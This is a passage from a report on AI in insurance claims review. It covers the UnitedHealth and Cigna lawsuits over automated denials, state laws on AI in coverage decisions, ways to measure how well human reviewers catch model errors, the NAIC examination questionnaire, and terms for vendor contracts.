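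That division of work resembles the common advice to automate approvals and leave denials to people. But the same document explains that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's need for care. Although a coordinator remains responsible for the schedule, an early predicted discharge could lead to an early review, and a patient can't lose coverage on a day when nobody reviews their case. The prediction can therefore affect who gets denied even if the physician never sees it.

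In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the legal claims against UnitedHealth because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. Two contract claims survived because the company's coverage documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The court can examine whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without deciding whether any patient deserved more care.

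In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs support their request for money by arguing that members overpaid for insurance because the price included a human review they didn't get. On that theory, even a member whose denial was medically correct might have lost money.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, gives the best picture of what an insurer may have to hand over in such a case. UnitedHealth must produce:

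- documents on how nH Predict works, its development goals, and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions
- projected savings on post-acute care claims from the purchase of naviHealth
- performance evaluations, pay and discipline records for the coordinators and physicians who make recommendations on this care
- the work of the company's internal AI Review Board on nH Predict, and the names of the board's members
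- policies and training from 2017 onwards, so that the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after the tool arrived

The court refused the plaintiffs' request for the source code, data, rules and medical guidelines behind nH Predict. It also did not decide the central question of whether anyone used the tool to make coverage decisions.

Two figures in the dispute are less conclusive than they seem. According to a Senate report cited in the order, UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using the review company naviHealth and the nH Predict tool in 2019. Because it adopted both together, the increase can't show which was responsible. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports that the plaintiffs also allege UnitedHealth knew the tool had "a 90% error rate". In the complaint, they base this on the share of appealed denials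 that were reversed, and put the share of members who appeal at about 0.2%. If both figures are right, 18 of every 10,000 denials were reversed on appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so 90% may be far too high for the other denials, but the low number of appeals doesn't show that those denials were correct.

On 1 September 2026, UnitedHealth won permission to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The court's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for seeking class certification, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of all affected members, and set the trial for December 2027. The September hearing may have changed those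 dates.

### Cigna and the batches of claims

The Cigna case began with a news investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), which reported that company doctors were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former doctor said. The investigation reported that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

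The system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis codes that Cigna's policies accept for it. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs say that doctors rubber-stamped the mismatches in batches, while Cigna says that PxDx speeds up approvals and that its medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before signing a denial. Cigna also calls the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate and says that its doctors would reverse a denial on appeal if they received evidence that the service was necessary.

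By Cigna's account, a quick review may be enough because the reviewer only has to check whether a code appears on a list. But if a clinic enters the wrong code for a patient who needs the test, a reviewer who sees only the codes would miss the mistake, even though the doctor's notes would reveal it. The patient would have to notice the error and appeal.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. It also removed three of the six plaintiffs, who lacked standing to argue that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The remaining plaintiffs can still argue that Cigna breached its duty under federal employee-benefits law to follow plan documents and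 act in members' interests, and that it broke California's unfair competition law because a state statute requires licensed professionals to decide medical necessity. The court has not ruled on whether either claim is true.

One more plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), so two remained. Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the proposed timetable, the plaintiffs would file for class certification on 29 October 2026 and Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027. A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

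### What carries over to language models

All three suits concern predictive or rule-based systems, not language models. nH Predict bases its estimates on similar patients, PxDx matches codes, and the State Farm complaint is about fraud screening. No court in these cases has held that using such a system is unlawful in itself.

The surviving contract claims in the UnitedHealth case would work the same way if the tool were a language model. If an insurer promises in a policy, on a website or in a denial letter that an adjuster will decide each claim, a customer can argue that it broke that promise, even if the decision was right. Before introducing a model, an insurer should collect all such promises and compare them with what its reviewers do.

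The discovery order also matters for preference tuning. A court interested in a tool's development goals might well want the instructions given to the people who compared drafts. An instruction to prefer the cheaper outcome in doubtful cases would be powerful evidence for a claimant. The Minnesota court protected the tool's "rules", so an insurer could argue that labelling instructions belong in that category. Even so, the insurer would be unwise to write any instruction it couldn't defend in public.

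A language model also gives the reviewer less reason to open the file, because its fluent two-page summary and recommendation look like the work of somebody who has read it. PxDx doesn't create this problem, since a doctor who sees a mismatched code knows that it is only a code.

### Laws on AI in health-claim review

Regulation of human review has gone furthest in health insurance. State legislatures are moving from general AI laws to rules for coverage decisions, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026). KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) links interest in consumer protection to insurers' growing use of AI to review claims.

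California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity in utilization review. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may do that, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. A tool can't base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and its use must not discriminate. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it would hardly matter whether PxDx is an "algorithm", which Cigna (2025) denied in its answer to the lawsuit.

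The word "delay" could extend the law beyond denials. If a model ranks requests and leaves some at the bottom of the queue for a week, the insurer might be using software to delay care, even if a doctor eventually approves every request.

Texas's SB 815 of 2025 bans adverse determinations made "wholly or partly" by an automated system, but allows such systems for administrative support and fraud detection. A model that puts a patient's records in date order seems to be providing administrative support. If it also adds "criteria not met" and a doctor then agrees, the model has arguably made part of the determination, so the safest design for Texas leaves that line out.

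In September 2026, Connecticut's comptroller, Sean Scanlon, announced rules for how health insurers use AI in two plans for public employees. The plans have more than 270,000 members, according to *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans* (Udoma, 2026). The rules apply only to these plans, but Scanlon wants legislators to enact similar ones for every state-regulated health plan, according to *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (Golvala, 2026). The rules are separate from the insurance department's proposal on continuous testing that Rodriguez described.

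Many patients fall outside state laws of this kind. Federal law largely keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, and the Medicare Act overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, so a law like California's would do little for the patients in the UnitedHealth case. Federal Medicare rules do require a physician or other appropriate professional to review a denial based on medical necessity. None of the three state laws covers the kitchen leak, so an insurer has to design its own limits for that case.

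### Which outcomes software may decide

A common design lets software pay claims but not deny them. A wrong payment costs the insurer money, but a wrong denial harms the claimant, who may never appeal. The table applies this reasoning to home claims.

| Outcome | Who decides | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a small, clear claim in full | Software | Whether some groups get quick payment less often |
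| Pay less than the owner claimed | Adjuster, because this is a partial denial | Amounts compared across groups |
| Ask for more documents | Software for a standard first request, then an adjuster | Number of requests per claim |
| Refer for a fraud investigation | Adjuster who has read the file | Referrals that found nothing, by group |
| Deny | Adjuster, after recording a finding of fact | Blind second review of a sample |
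| Decide an appeal | Someone new, without the model's recommendation | Share of denials reversed |

The first row needs the most care. If the model approves 60% of one group's claims within minutes and 40% of another's, the second group waits longer on average and answers more questions, even though no one has received an automated denial. The State Farm plaintiffs allege something close to this. The Texas bulletin may require a person to agree even to these payments.

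Ujué Agudo and colleagues found in 2024 that wrong automated advice harmed people's judgments more when they saw it before judging for themselves than when they saw it afterwards. When a claim may be denied, the adjuster can therefore record a provisional decision before seeing the model's. This loses some of the time the tool was supposed to save, so the insurer could reserve this order of work for claims where the evidence is mixed.

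A *blind second review* applies the outcome test's blind check to new decisions. An insurer that denies 2,000 claims a year would need about 33 hours to review a random 5% of them, at 20 minutes a file. It should also review some paid claims, because reviewing only denials can't reveal claims that were paid by mistake.

### What an override rate near zero means

The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. Suppose adjusters change 0.5% of the model's recommended denials. If e is the share of those recommendations that are wrong and d is the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, then

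override rate = e × d,

leaving aside correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly overturn. Very different departments can produce the same 0.5%.

| Per 1,000 recommended denials | Accurate model, careful review | Poor model, absent review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 6 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 5 | 5 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong denials sent to claimants | 1 | 95 |

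An insurer can tell the two columns apart by using *seeded errors*, but not from the override rate alone. It takes files for which experienced adjusters have established the right answer, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and mixes them into the normal queue. Reviewers know that the queue contains such files but not which ones they are. If they catch 50 of 60, d is about 0.83, and the model's error rate is 0.5% ÷ 0.83, or 0.6%. If they catch 3 of 60, d is 0.05 and the error rate is about 10%.

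The second estimate is rough. With 3 catches in 60, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 1% to 14%, so the model's error rate could be anywhere from 4% to nearly 50%. Sixty seeds are enough to show that review is failing, but the insurer needs the blind second review to learn how often the model is wrong.

The calculation also assumes that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the errors are too obvious, such as a recommendation to deny a burst pipe claim as earthquake damage, the test will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. It is better to copy mistakes the model has made, such as misreading 2 January as 2 December, and to include files where the summary omits a fact that only the original documents contain. The insurer should use closed claims and block any letter or payment that a seeded file would trigger.

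Regularly seeding errors may improve review as well as measure it, because it makes errors less rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers of a good model face the same difficulty, since they may read hundreds of correct recommendations between errors.

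The same method can test whether reviewers protect all claimants equally. The insurer plants the same wrong denial under two claimant names, sends each version to different adjusters, and compares how often they catch the error. By the sample-size formula for outcome tests, about 80 reviews per group would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%.

Insurers also need to compare ordinary overrides by group. Suppose the model recommends denying 20% of all claims in each of two groups with similar claims, and adjusters reverse 10% of those recommendations for one group and 4% for the other. The final denial rates are then 18% and 19.2%. A test of the model alone would not show this gap, because the adjusters created it. The insurer therefore has to store both the recommendation and the final decision, and run the outcome test on each.

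When reviewers miss most of the seeds, the insurer can give them fewer files per day, hide the recommendation until the adjuster has made a finding, or switch off recommended denials and leave the model to organise the documents. Telling reviewers to pay more attention is unlikely to be enough. The insurer should also reopen the denials made when nobody was really checking, since in the second column of the table 95 of every 1,000 were wrong.

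## Overseeing vendors and preparing for a regulator's examination

An insurer that seeds errors and reruns its paired tests may have to show the results to a regulator. If a vendor tuned the model, the vendor holds much of the evidence, and the insurer may have no right to see it unless the contract grants one. It therefore helps to know before signing the contract what examiners are likely to request.

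### The examination supplement and its pilot

The NAIC's draft questionnaire that separates support, augmentation and automation is called the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, formerly the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Regulators can add its questions to a market conduct examination, which covers how a company treats its customers, or to a financial examination, which covers whether it can pay its claims. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, said regulators don't have to use it, according to *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (Hilton, 2025).

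The pilot began in March 2026 in California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Some of these states added the questions to examinations they had already planned, while others sent them separately, according to the NAIC minutes for August.

The working group scheduled version 5.0 for 30 days of public comment in September. It planned to publish version 6.0 in October and to consider version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's fall meeting in Dallas, in mid-November. It is unclear whether that vote took place. Even after adoption, each state could choose whether to use the supplement and could edit the questions, so an insurer should ask its examiner which version applies. Version 5.0 has four parts:

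- *Exhibit A* is a count. For each of 13 areas, from marketing to reinsurance, the company reports how many AI systems it uses and how many of its models have a direct consumer impact or a material financial impact. It also supplies an inventory with a risk level for each model.
- *Exhibit B* covers the AI program, including the board's role, the handling of complaints, and whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who built it. For systems that affect consumers directly, one version also covers any staff cuts that came with them.
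- *Exhibit C* has 15 questions about each high-risk model. The company sets its own criteria for high risk.
- *Exhibit D* lists 25 types of data, such as aerial images and job history, with space for the source of each.

An examiner can start with Exhibit A and stop there if the company uses little AI or only low-risk systems.

Version 5.0 of the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* makes the request for an inventory explicit and adds questions about explainability and vendors' models, according to a staff summary of the changes. It also adds guidance on machine learning, which includes the statistical formulas that actuaries use to set rates. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* treated this as a broadening of the pilot.

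The new version also makes clear that regulators want to know a system's *inherent risk*, meaning its risk before any controls. Human review is a control, so a company can't rate a claims summariser as low risk on the grounds that an adjuster will catch its mistakes.

### Objections from insurers and consumer advocates

Trade groups heavily criticised the questionnaire before the pilot began, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Their main concerns included the work of answering it and the confidentiality of the answers.

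A company that operates in all 12 pilot states could face a considerable burden, since each state can edit the questions. Version 5.0 offers some relief by letting a company suggest submitting its existing inventory instead of filling in the counts. The company can also point to answers it has already given another state, which regulators may accept if those answers are still current. According to minutes in the NAIC (2026) papers, regulators discussed separate questionnaires for market and financial examiners but kept a single one, partly because they are short of resources. One regulator argued that financial risk is inseparable from potential harm to consumers.

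How well a company's answers are protected depends on the state, because the draft says regulators keep them confidential "consistent with the requesting state's relevant authority". State laws generally protect the papers of a formal examination, but a state that sends the questions outside an examination may have to rely on a different law with weaker protection. The drafters say regulators should cite both the law that authorises the request and the law that protects the reply. A company can at least check those citations before it sends anything sensitive.

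In 2023, when the NAIC was drafting its model bulletin, Birnbaum's Center for Economic Justice, a consumer advocacy group, argued that regulators should require tests of consumer outcomes instead of relying on insurers' own governance. The same criticism applies to the supplement, because most of Exhibit B concerns policies and procedures. An insurer could answer all of it well and still deny one group's covered claims twice as often as another's. The drafters say the questions about the AI program create no new requirements, so a duty to run any particular test would have to come from another rule.

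### Exhibit C for a claims summariser

Suppose an insurer in Connecticut licenses a tool that summarises home water-damage claims, and the vendor built the tool by tuning another company's language model. The table gives shortened versions of the 15 questions, with invented answers.

| | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name and version | Water-claim summariser 3.2, with prompt version 14 |
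| 2 | Use and purpose | Summarises claim files for staff adjusters; not for fraud referrals or renewals |
| 3 | Model type | Generative |
| 4 | Implementation date | 2 March 2026; current version since 14 September 2026 |
| 5 | Who developed it | A vendor, by tuning another developer's model |
| 6 | Purchased or custom-built, and can the company modify it? | Licensed standard product; the company can change the prompt and retrieval but not the weights |
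| 7 | Risk classification | High, before controls |
| 8 | Risks | A missing or distorted fact could lead to a wrongful denial or a low payment, possibly more often for some groups |
| 9 | Limitations | English and Spanish only; unreliable on handwriting |
| 10 | Automate, augment or support | Support by design; treated as augmentation because an omission can change the decision |
| 11 | Testing, validation and monitoring | Adjusters checked 2,240 summaries (280 files in eight versions). Decisive facts appeared in 94% to 95%, whichever signal changed. The limit is a gap of 2 points. Each month, adjusters review 5% of denials blind |
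| 12 | Last test | 9 September 2026 |
| 13 | Effect on financial statements, risk assessment or controls | None directly, but adjusters may use the summaries when they set reserves (money held for open claims) |
| 14 | Legal review | Each quarter, lawyers compare a sample of files with Connecticut's law on unfair claims practices |
| 15 | Regulatory actions | None |

The insurer added the second date in row 4. Without it, a company could report a launch on 2 March and a test on 20 February, and the form would show no problem even if the vendor had replaced the model in September.

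### A summary that only "supports" the decision

In Exhibit A, a model has a direct consumer impact only if it augments or automates a decision. The summariser doesn't suggest decisions, so the company could enter zero in the claims row, and an examiner who saw the zero might never send Exhibit C. The tool would still count toward the total number of AI systems and belong in the AI program.

A summary can change a decision by leaving something out. Suppose the model omits a decisive fact, such as the loud bang, from 5% of 1,000 summaries, and adjusters open the original file for 60% of claims. They would decide about 20 claims without the decisive fact. On the narrow reading, the model would count as having no direct consumer impact in any of them.

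The draft can be read more broadly. Under its definition, the term is less relevant to back-office tools that do not "materially affect an outcome for a specific consumer", and a misleading summary may well have such an effect. Row 10 also lists "support" as a possible answer, so the drafters seem to have expected some high-risk models to have a support role. The insurer can test the summary's effect by having some adjusters decide a set of claims from the full file alone and others decide the same claims from the file and the summary. If the summary changes their decisions, the insurer should count the model.

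### A testing question with no measure or threshold

Row 11 contains far more than the form requires. The original question lists unfair discrimination as one example of what a company might test, along with accuracy and drift (a decline in performance over time). It specifies no measure, sample size or threshold.

An examination can reward a weak test. Suppose that changing the claimant's name makes a model omit a decisive fact in 5% of files. An insurer that tests only 20 files has a 36% chance of finding no such omissions, since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. It could then truthfully report that it tested for unfair discrimination and found none. An insurer that tested the same model on 280 files would expect to find about 14 omissions and would have to report them. An examiner who compared the two reports might conclude that the more careful insurer had the worse model.

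Examiners have good reasons to leave a single threshold out of the questionnaire, since state laws differ, a tolerance that suits premiums would be too loose for claims, and a questionnaire can't create a legal limit. But they could require each company to report its own measure, the number of cases, the result for each group, the tolerance and the name of the person who accepted it. Until they do, the insurer should volunteer these details, because a figure such as "2 points" means little without them.

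### Data that nobody at the insurer can itemise

Exhibit D lists 25 types of data. The company names the source of each type used to train or test the model and leaves the other rows blank. This works for a pricing formula with 30 variables. But a language model's pre-training text almost certainly included incomes, diagnoses, crime statistics and job histories, and neither the vendor nor the insurer has a list of what it contained. Blank rows would imply that the developer used no such data, and answering "yes" to all 25 would be useless.

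The claim files cause a similar problem. They have no field for household composition, yet an owner may mention a wife, two children and a lodger while describing the leak. Under version 5.0, an examiner may also request a data dictionary, which defines every variable in a dataset, but free text has no fixed variables to define.

The supplement's appendix includes a definition of "externally trained models", which covers models that a third party pre-trained on outside data, but the term doesn't appear in any of the questions. An insurer can attach a page that describes its data in four layers instead:

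- *Pre-training text.* Write "unknown in detail" and attach whatever the developer has published.
- *Tuning data.* List the types of data and their sources as far as the vendor discloses them, and note what it refused to disclose.
- *Claim files and retrieved documents.* List the documents that the model processes in daily use, including personal details that often turn up in them.
- *Test files.* Describe where the files came from and which signals the tester changed.

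### The NAIC's proposed framework for vendors

Insurance regulators usually have to question the insurer about a model because they have much less direct authority over the model's vendor. Another NAIC working group is trying to change this. In December 2025 it published a proposed risk-based framework for companies that sell data and models to insurers (Foley & Lardner, *NAIC Fall Meeting Update*, 2025). It discussed possible revisions on 23 March 2026 (Silverstein, *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting*, 2026).

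NAIC staff now refer to a "Third Party Registration Framework", which suggests that vendors would have to register with regulators. Staff drew on the framework's language when they defined a third party in the supplement as an organisation other than the insurer that provides "services, data, or other resources related to AI". If the framework uses the same definition, it could cover the summariser's vendor, the developer of the underlying model and even a firm that supplied the labellers. Full duties would be hard to justify for a developer that sells a general model and may not know that an insurer uses it, so a lot depends on how regulators interpret "risk-based".

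The framework creates no duties for vendors yet, and each state would have to put it into force. Registration alone wouldn't let an insurer test a vendor's model or find out when it changes, so the insurer needs a contract that provides for both.

### What to put in the contract

The model bulletin recommends two contract terms where they are appropriate and available: audit rights or independent audit reports, and the vendor's cooperation with regulators' inquiries. Imsirovic told the NAIC working group that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than controls that the insurer runs itself. For a tuned language model, an insurer should ask for six things:

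- *Testing rights.* The insurer may run its own test files, including pairs that differ only in a name, and may show the results to regulators. The vendor may not train on those files. The price per output matters too, since a full paired test needs 22,400 outputs.
- *Notice of changes.* The vendor gives written notice before it changes the model, its own part of the prompt, the retrieval system or a filter. The notice period should allow for a full test. If adjusters check 2,240 summaries at five minutes each, they need about 187 hours. Four adjusters working on this for six hours a day would take eight working days, so 14 days' notice would leave almost no time to fix a problem. Sixty days would be more realistic.
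- *Version pinning.* The insurer stays on the version it tested until it accepts a new one. Developers retire old versions, so the vendor should state how long it can keep this promise and pass on any retirement notice at once.
- *Records of the tuning data.* The vendor supplies its labelling instructions, a description of the labellers and a breakdown of the preference data. If it considers these trade secrets, an independent auditor could inspect them instead. The contract should also settle whether the vendor may use this insurer's claim files to tune a product for its competitors.
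- *Logs.* For every claim, someone keeps the input, the full prompt, any retrieved documents, the model version and the output. They should last for as long as a claimant can sue or a regulator can examine the decision, which may be years after the vendor has retired the model.
- *Exit.* The insurer can switch the tool off immediately, return to an earlier version, and take its logs, prompts and labels with it in a usable format. Connecticut's proposal on halting unauthorised AI actions, which Rodriguez reported, would make the off switch more important for agents. The insurer also needs a way to process claims without the tool. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compared this to planning for the disappearance of a key employee.

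A small insurer may not get all six. The vendor may itself rent the underlying model from a developer, so it can't keep a version available longer than the developer does. An insurer that can't get notice of changes could rerun a small fixed set of files every week and look for sudden shifts in the results, or limit the tool to work where mistakes are easy to reverse. An insurer that runs an open model on its own systems would control the versions and logs, but it still wouldn't know everything that went into pre-training.

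### The evidence file for a tuned model

None of the supplement's questions mentions tuning, so much of what an insurer needs to keep on record about a tuned model goes beyond what an examiner would request under version 5.0.

| Record | What to keep | Does version 5.0 request it? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling instructions | Every version, with its dates and the lawyer who reviewed it | No |
| Labellers | Their jobs, training and location, how the company paid them, and how often they agreed | No |
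| Preference data | Number of pairs by state, type of claim, language and preferred outcome, and the source of each batch | Partly; Exhibit D covers types and sources of data, but not labels |
| Results before tuning | Paired and outcome tests on the starting model | No |
| Results after tuning | The same tests on the same files, including failures | Partly; Exhibit C covers testing in general and the date of the last test |
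| Approvals | Who accepted the model and the tolerance, on what evidence | No; Exhibit B covers governance roles, but not the sign-off for one model |
| Retest triggers | Events that require a new test, and what happened each time | Partly; Exhibit C covers monitoring, but has no field for triggers |
| Human review | Override rates, seeded errors and blind reviews | Partly; Exhibit B covers whether a human is in the loop and how the company finds errors |
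| Vendor oversight | The signed contract, change notices and the vendor's own tests | Partly; Exhibit B covers policies and testing, but not the contract |

The record of the labellers should include their pay and location, since both can affect which drafts they prefer.

The composition of a vendor's preference data can explain an otherwise puzzling mistake. Suppose the vendor used 12,000 pairs, and 9,000 of them came from one Texas office whose policies excluded any leak lasting more than seven days. The tuned model might then describe a ten-day leak in Connecticut as "long-term", even though the policy there covers leaks of up to 14 days. A breakdown of the pairs by office could let the insurer find the cause in an afternoon, when it might otherwise spend weeks rewriting the prompt.

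Results from before tuning matter because the final figures don't show what the tuning did. Suppose a tuned model's summaries include the decisive facts 97% of the time with one set of names and 92% with another. If the figures before tuning were 88% and 85%, the summaries improved for both sets of names, but the gap widened from 3 points to 5. If they were 94% and 84%, tuning halved the gap. Neither an examiner nor the executive deciding whether to tune the model again can distinguish these cases from the final figures alone.

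The insurer should choose its retest triggers in advance, or staff will be tempted to decide that each change is too small to require a retest. Reasonable triggers include a new model version, an edited prompt, a new retrieval source, a change in the law, use in another state and a sudden rise in complaints. The file should also record what the company did after each test. Imsirovic told regulators that monitoring that never leads to action is weak evidence of control. A record of one update the company held back, and why, would probably persuade an examiner more than two years of passed tests.

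The insurer should assume that a court could order it to hand over this file, even if a regulator would keep it confidential. The court in the UnitedHealth case ordered similar records to be handed over. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise writing less down, but without these records the insurer would struggle to explain to a court or an examiner why it approved the model, and once the people who tuned the model had left, nobody would know which labels to correct.
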